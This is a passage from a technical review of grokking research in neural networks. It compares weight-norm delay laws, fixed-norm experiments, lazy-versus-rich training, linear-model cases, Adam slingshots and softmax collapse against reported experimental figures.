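assuming equal learning rates for decoder and embeddings. The first term is the earlier formula, and the second is the extra time spent sliding along the edge.

This explains why the embeddings keep moving after the decoder has fitted the data, which the representation hypothesis did not. Weight decay repeatedly spoils the fit a little, and the gradient repairs it by improving the embeddings. The map also reproduces the effect of training set size. The angle θ was smaller with 55 training examples than with 45, which means a shorter delay, and with 35 or 25 the edge did not lead to the generalising solution. For images of digits, the same analysis predicts no grokking at standard scale, because raw pixels are already a good enough representation and the test loss hardly depends on messiness.

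In a transformer learning addition modulo 113, the weight norm broadly rose while the network was fitting the training set, peaked while it was overfitting, and fell below its starting value when it generalised. When Liu, Michaud and Tegmark set the initial norm to 0.8 times the standard value and kept it there, training and test accuracy rose almost together. When the norm was not constrained, the time to generalise was inversely proportional to weight decay over roughly two orders of magnitude, though some random seeds were consistently slower than others.

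In arithmetic, then, the network acquires the troublesome norm during training. Varma and colleagues go further and reverse cause and effect, according to the summary in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025). On this view, generalisation is delayed because the network is slow to learn an efficient circuit that generalises. Once it has learned that circuit, weight decay can then lower the norm without harming accuracy. Plots of norm and accuracy over time cannot distinguish the two accounts, since both predict that the norm falls around the time of generalisation.

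### Delay laws and measured delays

Truong and colleagues derived a law of the same form as the one in *Omnigrok*. In their law, the delay is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the weight norm at memorisation to the norm after generalisation. They tested it in 293 training runs, mostly of one-layer transformers learning modular addition from half of the addition table.

Their figures allow a direct check of the formula. At modulus 53 the squared norm fell from 5,366 to 188, so the norm fell by a factor of 5.3. With a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay 1, the formula gives a delay of ln 5.3 / 0.001, or just under 1,700 steps. The networks took 2,086 on average. At modulus 127 the squared norm fell from 3,207 to 428, for which the formula gives about 1,000 steps, and the networks took 585. Across 49 runs with seven moduli, the predicted and measured delays had a correlation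 of 0.91. The formula therefore ranks the delays well but understates how much they differ. Between the smallest and the largest modulus, the measured delay shrank 3.6-fold, while the predicted delay shrank only 1.7-fold.

The results for learning rate fit the theory less well. A learning rate 20 times lower should make the delay about 20 times longer. When Truong and colleagues lowered it from 0.002 to 0.0001, the average time to generalise rose from 840 steps to about 100,000, a factor of 119. They ran five seeds at each rate, and one at the lowest rate never generalised.

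The assumption that the gradient no longer matters may be part of the problem. Truong and colleagues measured the squared norm shrinking towards its final level at 0.14% per step, compared this with a nominal decay of 0.1%, and concluded that AdamW speeds up the fall. But removing 0.1% from every weight removes 0.2% from the squared norm. The fall was therefore slower than decay alone would make it, as one would expect if the gradient of cross-entropy was still making the weights larger.

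In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained four-layer feed-forward networks on 20% of the addition table modulo 97, using gradient descent with momentum and three seeds for each value of weight decay. The mean delay was 220,000 steps at a decay of 0.0001, about 45,000 at 0.0005 and about 25,000 at 0.001. The delay multiplied by the decay is almost constant, which matches the formula. The exception was a decay of 0.002, at which the networks could no longer fit the training set.

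Manir and Rupa's transformers did not follow this pattern. The mean delay was 44,000 steps at weight decay 1, about 65,000 at decay 2 and 24,000 at decay 5. In Truong and colleagues' experiments, only three of ten transformers generalised at decay 2 and none at decay 5. The two groups used different widths, batch sizes and shares of the table. Manir and Rupa's transformer also had layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal vectors to a standard size and so weakens the link between the size of the weights and the size of the output.

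Manir and Rupa also recorded the norm at which six networks generalised, with one seed each. The five networks of equal width generalised at a root-mean-square weight between 0.016 and 0.025, which Manir and Rupa interpret as a threshold. Two of the five had the same starting norm, learning rate and weight decay, and differed only in their activation function, the nonlinear function applied at each neuron. Because they also generalised at nearly the same norm, the delay formula predicts nearly equal delays, but one took 54,000 steps and the other 180,000. Manir and Rupa suggest that the activation function changes how fast the norm falls. If so, the rate depends on the gradient as well as on the weight decay.

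Even a perfect inverse relation between delay and weight decay would not show that the weight norm causes the delay. Any explanation in which weight decay drives the transition to generalisation predicts a similar relation, including the competition that Varma and colleagues describe. Distinguishing these explanations requires changing the norm directly.

### Holding the norm in place

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) report such an experiment in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, a second paper from the group that derived the delay law. They trained two-layer feed-forward networks on modular addition with full batches and AdamW. Without intervention, the networks generalised within a narrow band of norms. At modulus 59 and weight decay 1, the average norm at generalisation stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the share of the addition table used for training rose from 30% to 65%.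 But the average was 63 at weight decay 0.3 and 49 at weight decay 3, so w_c is not a fixed property of the task.

They then trained each network until it fit its training set, and from then on rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of w_c. All versions of a run had the same starting weights and data. The table gives the median number of steps to generalise at two of the four learning rates, with 16 seeds in each cell and a limit of 30,000 steps.

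| Held norm | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 w_c | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 w_c | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 w_c | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 w_c | 27,925 | 16,893 |

At the lower learning rate, each 15% increase in the norm roughly tripled the delay, up to 1.15 w_c. In a finer series of runs, the delay grew exponentially with the norm up to 1.25 w_c and more slowly beyond that. The exponent was about the same for four moduli between 41 and 71.

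These results conflict with the strict form of either causal explanation. The networks generalised at every norm in the table, so they did not have to reach a particular norm first. Raising the norm delayed generalisation, so the norm cannot be merely a by-product of a circuit that was going to form anyway. Truong and colleagues had earlier concluded that a high norm prevents grokking, because at a learning rate of 0.001 no network held at 1.30 w_c generalised within 20,000 steps. Most did generalise when given 30,000 steps.

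The experiment also fits poorly with an earlier theorem by the same group. Truong and colleagues argued that a delay can occur only if the norm is higher at memorisation than after generalisation, yet networks with a fixed norm generalised thousands of steps late. This does not formally contradict the theorem, which covers training without such a constraint. But the last step of the proof excludes only delays "under the norm-separation mechanism", which makes the theorem much weaker than it sounds.

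Rescaling the weights at every step might itself slow training. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) tests this by training a feed-forward network until it has memorised, then training copies of it under different conditions. One copy has its norm held at the current value and another at 1.15 times that value, so both are rescaled at every step. The copy with the higher norm took 3.36 times as long to generalise at modulus 59 and 3.27 times as long at modulus 97, and the delay rose with the held norm in all twelve seeds at both moduli. This is strong evidence that the value of the norm matters in these networks. As its subtitle indicates, the paper takes the norm to act through the scale of the logits.

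The starting norm mattered much less. When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once and let training continue, the time to generalise stayed within about 15% of normal, because the norm soon returned to its usual course. Starting with small weights had no lasting effect either. The arithmetic experiment in *Omnigrok* shrank the starting weights and held them there, and holding them there probably caused most of the effect.

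The benefit of a low norm is also harder to separate from the effect of weight decay than the harm of a high norm is. Networks held below w_c generalised about as fast as free networks that reached the same norm through stronger weight decay, so Truong and colleagues do not claim the speed-up as a separate effect. The norm can also be too low, since at modulus 31, networks held at 0.85 w_c fitted the training set but did not generalise in the time allowed.

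The time a network takes to generalise can depend steeply on its weight norm, which may account for some of Howe's results. In the companion paper, training at a fixed norm was fast only at one exact value. Truong and colleagues found an even steeper dependence in a one-layer attention network without layer normalisation, where the median time was 718 steps at 0.85 w_c, 6,608 at w_c and 73,966 at 1.15 w_c. With a time limit in the tens of thousands of steps, a network whose norm was held slightly too high would appear unable to generalise. Howe also let the norm vary within a band while grouping examples by their true answers. With a target of 50 and a band of 40, one run in ten failed to generalise. With a target of 35 and a band of 15, all ten succeeded, at a median of 2.8 times the usual speed.

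### Grokking without a falling norm

Other researchers have reported results that don't fit the weight-norm explanation, several of which Truong and colleagues review. Golechha saw networks grok on digits and film reviews, two of the datasets in *Omnigrok*, at norms outside the expected range. Some grokked without weight decay while their norm rose. Minegishi and colleagues found that a sparse subnetwork generalised faster than a dense network with the same norm. Notsawo and colleagues (2025) produced grokking with regularisers that favour sparse or low-rank weights instead of small ones, and the norm often grew while the network generalised.

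These reports show that grokking does not always require the weight norm to fall. They do not contradict the fixed-norm experiments, which show that the norm can affect the timing of grokking in particular networks. Minegishi and colleagues' comparison shows only that two networks with equal norms can generalise at different speeds. Truong and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because their networks at a given norm also generalised faster with a higher learning rate.

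Lyle and colleagues instead attribute grokking to a rise in the effective learning rate, which for Adam is the learning rate divided by the weight norm. The same update changes a network less when its weights are large, so a falling norm raises the effective rate, and they argue that this increase lets the network replace its old features. They trained a one-layer transformer without layer normalisation on 20% of an addition table modulo 117 for a million steps. In one set of runs they let the norm vary, and in the other they periodically rescaled the weights to keep it roughly constant. The runs with a constant norm generalised quickly and consistently across random seeds, whereas those with a varying norm needed strong weight decay to do so. Among the runs with a varying norm, the learning rate had a stronger effect than the weight decay.

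This shows that the norm need not fall below its starting value. The norm may still matter, because keeping it constant also prevents the growth that normally accompanies memorisation. The results of Truong and colleagues are hard to explain by the effective learning rate alone. Going from 0.85 to 1.30 w_c raises the norm by 53%, so if only the effective learning rate mattered, a 53% higher learning rate should cancel the effect. But a network at 1.30 w_c with eight times the original learning rate was still 11 times slower than one at 0.85 w_c with the original rate. Truong and colleagues used a feed-forward network and Lyle and colleagues used a transformer, so the relative influence of the norm and the effective learning rate may depend on the architecture.

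Layer normalisation changed the results for both groups. In a transformer with layer normalisation, Truong and colleagues found that holding any single group of weights at a high norm delayed generalisation by a factor of about two at most. They conclude that the norm controls the timing only where it sets the scale of the network's output, and that layer normalisation breaks this connection. When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalisation to their transformer and kept the weight norms constant, it stopped generalising altogether. They attribute this to layer normalisation enlarging the inputs to the attention mechanism, which makes attention concentrate too sharply and become hard to train. A network can normally correct this by shrinking the matrices that compute the attention scores, but fixed norms prevent it from doing so. Generalisation returned when they applied weight decay to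 the scale parameters of the layer normalisation.

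## Late change from fixed to learned features

Truong and colleagues traced the effect of the weight norm to the scale of the network's output. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that a network with a large output scale can fit its training set by changing its weights very little. It therefore keeps the features it started with and learns better ones only later. On this view, large initial weights are one of several ways to produce the delay in generalisation.

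### Lazy and rich training

Write f(w, x) for the network's output on input x with weights w, and w₀ for the initial weights. As long as the weights stay close to w₀,

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x), taken at the initial weights w₀, lists how much the output for x would change with each weight. Training is lazy when the linear approximation built from this gradient holds throughout. The network then behaves as a linear model whose features are the gradient's entries, and training changes only their coefficients.

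The product ∇f(w₀, x) · ∇f(w₀, x′) for two inputs is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much a training step on x changes the output for x′. If the kernel is near zero for 6 + 8 and 5 + 9, training on one sum barely changes the output for the other. In lazy training the kernel keeps its initial value. In rich training the weights move far enough to change the features, and therefore the kernel, so inputs that share an answer can become similar.

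Multiplying a network's output by a large number α makes training lazier. Each change in the weights has α times the effect on the output, so the network fits the data with smaller weight changes, which leave its features almost unchanged. Large initial weights, very wide layers and scaled-down labels also make training lazier.

Kumar and colleagues identify the memorising solution with the one that lazy training finds. They expect grokking under three conditions:

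- the initial kernel suits the task badly;
- the training set is large enough for the network to generalise eventually, but not so large that training and test loss fall together;
- the network starts out lazy.

### A network that has to learn a square

Their main example is a regression task. The inputs have D random coordinates, and the target is half the square of the input's component along one hidden direction. The network averages the outputs of N neurons:

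f(w, x) = (α/N) Σ φ(w_i · x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h².

The number ε sets how much weight the initial kernel gives to quadratic functions. Learning the target takes on the order of D² examples with fixed features, but only on the order of D if the network learns features. With a training set between those two sizes, the network can generalise, but only by changing its features.

Kumar and colleagues trained this network with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network first fitted the data partly with linear functions, which are useless for a purely quadratic target, and the test loss rose. After 1,000 to 2,000 epochs the neurons began to align with the hidden direction, and the test loss fell. In this model the test loss is an exact sum of three terms, for the overall size of the weights, their misalignment and the leftover linear part, so one can see directly what caused the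 rise and the later fall. The weight norm increased as the network grokked.

Raising α lengthened the delay, and a small enough α removed it. Kumar and colleagues adjusted the learning rate so that early training ran at the same speed for every α. A very large α also harmed the final result, because the network hardly left the lazy regime. Lowering ε, which makes the initial kernel less suitable, also lengthened the delay but reduced the final test loss. A network has to replace its initial features if they are poor, but not if they are passable.

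They also varied the task while keeping α fixed. They ranked patterns over random inputs by how strongly the initial kernel represents them, then used one pattern at a time as the labels. With the top pattern, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th, the network grokked, and with the 100th, it never generalised.

Changing α alone also lengthened the grokking delay or removed it in three settings from earlier work: the handwritten digits and the student–teacher task of *Omnigrok*, and the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues. The initial weight norm was the same throughout the comparisons on digits and on the student–teacher task, so the norm alone cannot determine the delay. In the regression task, however, the outcome depended mainly on α multiplied by the square of the initial weight scale, so the two controls are closely related. The experiments in these three settings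 show that output scale affects the delay, but they are weaker evidence that it does so by holding the features fixed. The changing alignment in the regression task is more direct evidence for that mechanism.

In a last example, Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons on addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent and again no weight decay. This is another case of grokking without a falling norm, since the network's norm rose. It provides little evidence about long delays on scarce data, however, because the training set contained 90% of the table, leaving only 53 equations for testing. Their theory also gives no formula for the length of the delay.

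### A proof of a sharp switch

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) does derive such a formula, for networks with large initial weights and a small amount of weight decay. It assumes that the network is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. Many simple networks without normalisation layers have this property.

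Homogeneity creates a puzzle for the weight-norm explanation. Rescaling all the weights of a homogeneous classifier leaves its answers unchanged, so the same classifiers are available at every norm. In the talk *Toward Demystifying Grokking*, Hu, who co-wrote the paper, therefore asks why the norm should matter at all, and what would determine the norm at which networks generalise.

The proof answers by following the norm and the direction of the weights separately. Training starts from sθ₀, where s is a large number and θ₀ is a fixed set of weights for which the output is zero. Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate η, with steps small enough to treat training as continuous. Under weight decay γ, the weights stay close to se^(−γt)θ₀ for a long time. The norm shrinks exponentially and the direction barely moves. By homogeneity, the output is then approximately

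(se^(−γt))^L × [∇f(θ₀, x) · (small change in direction)].

While the factor in front is large, a tiny change in direction is enough to fit the training set. The network therefore goes on using its initial features even after its norm has fallen a long way. The factor stops being large at about

t = ln(s)/γ,

or ln(s)/(ηγ) steps. In the limit of large s, Lyu and colleagues prove that at 0.999 times this moment the network is the classifier with the widest margin (the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training examples) among those built on its initial features. At 1.001 times this moment, it satisfies the first-order conditions for having the smallest weight norm that still classifies every training example with a margin of at least 1. They prove a similar result for regression.

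Hu illustrates the regression case with a three-by-three multiplication table in which four entries are missing:

| Known entries | Early solution | Late solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1, ?, 3 | 1, 0, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| ?, ?, 6 | 0, 0, 6 | 2, 4, 6 |
| 3, 6, ? | 3, 6, 0 | 3, 6, 9 |

Both solutions fit the five known entries. The early solution relies on the initial features, which provide no basis for filling the gaps with anything but zero. The late solution minimises the nuclear norm (the sum of the table's singular values), which favours tables whose rows are multiples of one another.

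The formula has the same form as the one in *Omnigrok* but rests on a different claim. *Omnigrok* argues that the solutions that generalise lie near a particular norm. In Lyu and colleagues' theorem, the norm falls throughout the plateau with almost no effect on the network's answers. The norm matters because it eventually becomes too small for the network to fit the data with its initial features. Whether the resulting change in features improves test accuracy depends on the task.

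Lyu and colleagues show this with a linear classifier in which each coefficient is the square of a trainable weight. Early training favours solutions that spread the coefficients over many inputs, and late training favours solutions that use only a few. When three inputs determined the label, the classifier grokked. When the data suited the spread-out solution, test accuracy was perfect early in training and dropped suddenly much later, which they call misgrokking. Weight decay shrank large initial weights in both cases, so a fall in the weight norm does not by itself produce generalisation.

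The theorem also explains why the jump is sharp, but only relative to the total training time, because the window between 0.999 and 1.001 of a very long delay can still contain many steps. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) raise the more serious objection that first-order conditions do not guarantee that the network has found the best solution, so the general theorem does not prove that the network generalises late.

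Lyu and colleagues tested whether the pattern held in modular arithmetic by training a two-layer network on 40% of the addition table modulo 97, with full batches. The network fitted the training set within a million steps and generalised after roughly ten times as many. At their learning rate of 0.002 and weight decay of 0.0001, decay alone shrinks the norm by a factor of e in five million steps, so it could plausibly account for the timing. Larger initial weights or weaker decay delayed the jump in test accuracy further. Without any decay, the network still reached perfect test accuracy, but gradually, so weight decay better explains why the jump was sharp than why the network generalised.

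Hu describes a separate proof for a two-layer network with small initial weights and no weight decay. The network is trained to classify four clusters of points whose classes no straight boundary can separate. After one step of gradient descent, it acts roughly as a linear classifier that fits every training label, including some deliberately wrong ones, but its accuracy on new points is no better than chance. Later its neurons align with the clusters and it generalises almost perfectly. Xu, Vardi and Safran point out that the proof shows poor generalisation only at that first step, so the delay could be very short.

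### Delayed generalisation with fixed features

*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking in other kinds of model, including a linear regression, which cannot learn features. This suggests that grokking does not always require new features. The regression had two training examples, each with one useful input and three misleading ones computed from it. The initial weight was 0.0005 on the useful input and 0.9 on each of the others. Accuracy on new examples lagged behind training accuracy from about epoch 20 to epoch 1,000 and then caught up. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they needed a very specific set-up to get this result.

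Miller and colleagues' Gaussian processes grokked from ordinary starting values. A Gaussian process predicts an answer from the answers to similar training examples, using a kernel to define similarity. Training here consisted of adjusting that kernel, including how quickly similarity falls with distance, so the model did not have fixed features in the relevant sense. It is therefore a poor counterexample to the feature-learning explanation. Neither kind of model grokked without the penalty on complexity.

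Around the same time, Levi, Beck and Bar-Sinai studied a linear model with random inputs. According to the summary by Gning and Dohmatob (2026) in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, the study explains long delays when the number of inputs is close to the number of training examples. It also shows that a sharp rise in accuracy can come from the scoring method. If an answer counts as correct when its error is below a threshold, a smoothly shrinking error produces a sudden jump in accuracy.

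Xu, Vardi and Safran give the clearest case, ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. The model predicts θ · φ(x), where φ(x) is a fixed list of m features and θ holds the trainable weights. When m is larger than the number of training examples n, there are at least m − n directions in which changing θ has no effect on any training prediction. The gradient of the training loss is zero in these directions, so only weight decay shrinks the random initial values, multiplying them by 1 − ηγ at each step, where η is the learning rate and γ is the weight decay strength. Until they have decayed, these values distort predictions on new inputs.

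This gives a simple estimate of the delay. Suppose the features are independent random numbers with variance 1/m, the initial weights have variance ν², and the target is small. Once the model has fitted the training set, its squared error on new inputs is about

((m − n)/m) ν² e^(−2ηγt),

where t now counts steps. The error falls to a threshold δ after

t ≈ ln((m − n)ν²/(mδ)) / (2ηγ).

In the standard experiment, n = 100, m = 1,000, ν² = 1, η = 1, γ = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01. The formula gives ln 90 / 0.0002, or about 22,500 steps. In the directions that the data constrain, the slowest error shrinks by about 0.5% per step, so the training error reaches the same threshold within about 400 steps. Xu, Vardi and Safran prove a looser lower bound, but at these values it still rules out generalisation before about step 12,000. Their experiments matched the predicted dependence on weight decay and initial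 scale.

The model can pass the 0.01 threshold in that experiment without learning the target. The target's weights have a norm of 1, so its average squared value on new inputs is 1/m, or 0.001, and a model that always answered zero would have an error that small. The late improvement therefore consists of removing the effect of the random initial weights. The general theorem also covers larger targets, given enough training data, but the delay has the same source. A model that started with all its weights at zero would not have this source of delay.

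Ridge regression still needs weight decay to produce delayed generalisation, but Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, produce it without weight decay or feature learning. They train a linear classifier, w · x + b, by plain gradient descent on data for which the best boundary passes through the origin. The weights w keep growing, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, while b settles at a constant that depends on the balance between the two classes among the training points nearest the boundary. If that constant is not zero, the boundary misses the origin by b divided by the norm of w. This error shrinks so slowly that it only about halves between a thousand steps and a million. Their definition of delay is lenient, though, because it measures how long test accuracy takes to come close to its best value and stay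 there, even if it was never poor before that.

Gning and Dohmatob's own model also groks without weight decay. Each input contains one core feature, equal to the label (+1 or −1) times a small strength r, and d features of pure noise. The prediction is uv times the core feature plus a weighted sum of the noise. The noise weights adjust quickly and fit most of the training labels by chance correlation. The contribution of the core feature, ruv, starts small and grows at a rate proportional to its own size, on a time scale of

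1 / (2r(1 − d/n)).

With 400 examples, 360 noise features and r = 0.01, this is 500 units of time (steps multiplied by the learning rate). Test accuracy reaches 95% when the core contribution reaches 0.83, where 1 is complete. According to their formula, that takes about 3,100 units starting from 0.01, and about 1,150 more if the starting value is ten times smaller. Even a weight decay of 0.001 prevents the model from ever reaching 95%.

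This model lies between the fixed-feature cases and neural networks. The input already contains the core feature, so the model doesn't have to learn it. But the gradient with respect to u is proportional to v, so the tangent kernel changes as v grows. The model therefore leaves the lazy regime as Kumar and colleagues define it.

### What the linear cases rule out

Linear models show that delayed generalisation does not always require a change of features, but they do not rule out that requirement for the tasks on which people usually study grokking. In ridge regression, the fixed features are already good enough, so the model generalises once weight decay has removed what remains of the random initial weights. For modular addition with unrelated input symbols, the corresponding solution does not generalise unless the training set is much larger. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de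 Jong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Mohamadi and colleagues that reaches this conclusion for networks in the kernel regime. In that setting, the network therefore has to change its features as well as forget its initial weights.

Learned features can be necessary for generalising on arithmetic even if part of the delay has the same cause as in ridge regression. A practical check is to fit a model to the same data using the network's initial features and well-chosen weight decay. If that model generalises, the delay may have nothing to do with feature learning.

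Several groups have found that the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay. Ridge regression, which uses fixed features, produces the same relation. Pracher and colleagues stress that the relation therefore cannot show that a network spent the delay learning features. Gning and Dohmatob suggest that the change from lazy to rich training may be one instance of a more general pattern, in which a fast process fits the data and a slower one makes the model generalise. That seems the better reading of the evidence so far. If it is right, a plateau followed by a jump is not enough to identify the slow process.

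### Weight decay as a cause of feature learning

Pracher and colleagues propose a specific link between weight decay and features. They consider homogeneous networks trained with squared loss and a weight-decay penalty. Such a network never fits its training targets exactly, because weight decay keeps pulling its outputs towards zero. If the kernel stays fixed for a while, the share of the target left unfitted along a given pattern in the data is

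Lγ / (Λ + Lγ),

where L is the degree of homogeneity, γ is the weight decay (suitably normalised) and Λ is the kernel's strength along that pattern. For a two-layer network L is 2. With γ = 0.001, the network misses only 0.2% of a pattern for which Λ = 1, but half of a pattern for which Λ = 0.002. The largest relative errors are therefore in the patterns that the current features represent worst.

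Those errors can then change the features. Correcting the output tends to raise Λ along a pattern that the task requires, while weight decay lowers it. The growth is slow because the error is roughly proportional to γ, and the number of steps it takes is inversely proportional to ηγ. Kumar and colleagues had already suggested that weight decay might push networks out of the lazy regime. *Omnigrok* contains a similar idea, in which weight decay worsens the fit and the gradient repairs it by making the embeddings more orderly. Pracher and colleagues' equations show why the repair should favour the missing patterns.

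In a two-layer network trained on half of the addition table modulo 97, periodic patterns in the kernel, like those the clock-face solution uses, grew stronger between steps 3,000 and 20,000. Training accuracy had levelled off for much of that period. This change in the kernel is better evidence for feature learning than the timing of the jump in test accuracy, because the kernel of a fixed-feature model does not change. Patterns that strengthen smoothly can still cause an abrupt rise in test accuracy if many test examples become correct at about the same pattern strength.

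Pracher and colleagues also trained 7,560 small networks on addition modulo 23 with different learning rates and weight decays. As the theory predicts, the time at which test accuracy began to rise was inversely proportional to ηγ, and strong weight decay prevented generalisation or even fitting. A grid of 1,890 transformers gave similar results, although attention and layer normalisation violate the theory's assumption of homogeneity. The theoretical boundaries between these outcomes have parameters fitted to the same results, so their agreement with the data only partly tests the theory. The theory also follows one pattern at a time and assumes without proof that correcting an error strengthens the kernel along that pattern.

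Weight decay cannot be the only cause of the late change to learned features, since Kumar and colleagues' networks learned features without it. In the regression task, the network's initial features fitted the training set imperfectly, and the remaining training error could cause the change.

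## Slingshots: spikes in the training loss

Kumar and colleagues got late generalisation from plain gradient descent without weight decay. Power and colleagues also used no weight decay in their million-step run on division, but they trained with Adam. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) studied a nearly identical set-up and found that, long after the network has fitted its training set, the training loss repeatedly shoots up and comes down again. They report that, without explicit regularisation, grokking almost never happens until these spikes have begun.

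### The cycle

Thilak and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with about 450,000 weights on division modulo 97. They used minibatches of 512 equations and Adam with a learning rate of 0.001. The network fitted the training set by about step 300, but its accuracy on held-out equations began to improve only after step 100,000.

They also tracked the norm of the last layer, the read-out. Once training accuracy was perfect, the network went through the same cycle again and again:

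1. The norm of the last layer grows rapidly. The training loss stays low and the features hardly change.
2. The training loss spikes, and the network gets some training equations wrong.
3. The norm levels off while the features change quickly. The loss then settles and the norm starts to grow again.

One such cycle is called a slingshot. Thilak and colleagues saw both slingshots and generalisation on 18 modular arithmetic datasets, which differed in the operation and the share of the table used for training. Slingshots also appeared in networks trained on as few as 200 photographs, and even in networks with only linear layers.

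Slingshots occurred with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, which all divide the gradient by a running average of its recent size. They did not occur with plain or momentum gradient descent, which has no such divisor, or with Adagrad, whose divisor is a running total that never falls. This suggests that slingshots need a divisor that can shrink.

Adam's denominator also contains a small constant, epsilon (10⁻⁸ by default), which prevents division by zero. When Thilak and colleagues raised epsilon on the division task, slingshots became rarer and generalisation came later. At 10⁻⁵, the network showed neither slingshots nor any generalisation in 500,000 updates. Every network in this comparison that grokked also had slingshots.

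This is weaker evidence for slingshots than it seems, because epsilon affects all movement of the weights late in training. Suppose the learning rate is 0.001 and a weight has a steady gradient of 10⁻⁸. With epsilon at 10⁻⁸, Adam moves the weight by 0.001 × 10⁻⁸ / (10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁸), or 0.0005 per step. With epsilon at 10⁻⁵, the step is about 500 times smaller. The network may have failed to generalise because its weights had almost stopped moving. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) reports cases in which a large epsilon stopped learning that would have continued with a smaller one.

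### A limit on curvature

Thilak and colleagues suspected that the last layer grows until the loss surface is too sharply curved for Adam, which then flings the weights into another region. They illustrate this with a simplified optimiser that has no running averages. In one dimension, take the loss ax²/2, where a is the curvature and ax the gradient. With learning rate μ, one update is

x ← x − μ · ax / (|ax| + ε).

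Near the minimum, |ax| is much smaller than ε, so the update multiplies x by about 1 − μa/ε. The distance to the minimum shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires

a < 2ε/μ.

At a learning rate of 0.001, the limit is 0.00002 for an epsilon of 10⁻⁸ and 0.02 for an epsilon of 10⁻⁵. If the curvature is 0.001, the larger epsilon gives a factor of 0.9, so x moves a tenth of the way to the minimum at each step. The smaller epsilon gives a factor of −99, so x lands 99 times as far away on the other side. No step can exceed the learning rate, so x ends up jumping back and forth by about 0.001 instead of diverging.

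The account explains why a large epsilon removes slingshots. Thilak and colleagues also measured the curvature in the direction of each update on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division tasks. It peaked briefly whenever the norm levelled off. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar disturbance in transformers trained with weight decay, where the lowest curvature in any direction, usually close to zero, became negative during slingshots. But a jump large enough to make a network misclassify its training data will change the curvature whatever its cause, so these measurements do not show what causes slingshots. Thilak and colleagues say they lack a satisfactory theory.

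### When adding to 1 has no effect

The competing explanation starts from the way computers store numbers. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits. After 1, the next number it can represent is 1 + 2⁻²³, or about 1.00000012. A computer rounds 1 + x to the nearest number it can store, so if x is below half that gap, about 6 × 10⁻⁸, the result is 1. The format can still represent x by itself, down to about 10⁻³⁸, because the numbers it can store lie much closer together near zero.

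Cross-entropy contains a sum of this kind. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) defines an example's margin m as the right answer's logit minus the logarithm of the sum of e^(logit) over all wrong answers. The probability of the right answer is then 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). Once m exceeds 16.6, e^(−m) is below 6 × 10⁻⁸, and the computer rounds 1 + e^(−m) to 1, which makes the probability exactly 1 and the loss exactly 0. If there are 97 possible answers and the wrong ones have equal logits, this happens when the right answer's logit exceeds theirs by about 21.2.

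The gradient on the right answer's logit is that answer's probability minus 1, so it also becomes exactly zero. The gradient on a wrong answer's logit is that answer's probability, which remains a small positive number. For the logits 9, −9 and −9, with the first answer right, the true gradients are −3.0 × 10⁻⁸, 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. The standard calculation returns 0 for the first, which removes the push towards a larger logit for the right answer, and leaves the other two unchanged.

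Prieto and colleagues named this softmax collapse. (They place the threshold at 2⁻²³ instead of half that value, which gives a margin of about 16.) To test its effect on grokking, they trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, using full batches and no weight decay. With enough training data, test accuracy rose until collapse set in, then stopped improving. Collapse came later in 64-bit arithmetic, so test accuracy rose further. It came earlier with less data, and with only 40% of the addition table for training, it came before test accuracy had improved at all, even in 64-bit arithmetic.

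Prieto and colleagues then produced the same effect on purpose. From epoch 6,000 on, they cut off the gradient from the right answers in a network that was generalising, and generalisation stopped.

They also tried to prevent collapse by replacing the exponential in softmax with a function that grows far more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0.

With this replacement, called StableMax, networks trained on 40% of the table grokked without weight decay, and their weight norm rose substantially as they grokked. With ordinary softmax, they had stayed at chance. Besides avoiding rounding, StableMax makes the loss fall roughly in inverse proportion to the logits instead of exponentially, so the gradient stays useful for much longer. The experiment therefore shows that grokking is possible without weight decay under these conditions, but not that rounding alone had prevented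 it.

### Gradients that only enlarge the logits

Margins of 17 or more are unusual in ordinary training. Prieto and colleagues give two reasons for them. Networks fit these small tables easily, and a homogeneous network can then keep lowering its loss just by scaling up its weights, without changing any answer. They call this scaling naïve loss minimisation. They found that after a network has fitted its training set, its updates increasingly point in the same direction as its weights. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the two reached 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.

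They therefore wrote an optimiser, ⊥Grad, that removes this part of the gradient. If w is the vector of weights and g the gradient, it uses

g − (w·g / w·w) w,

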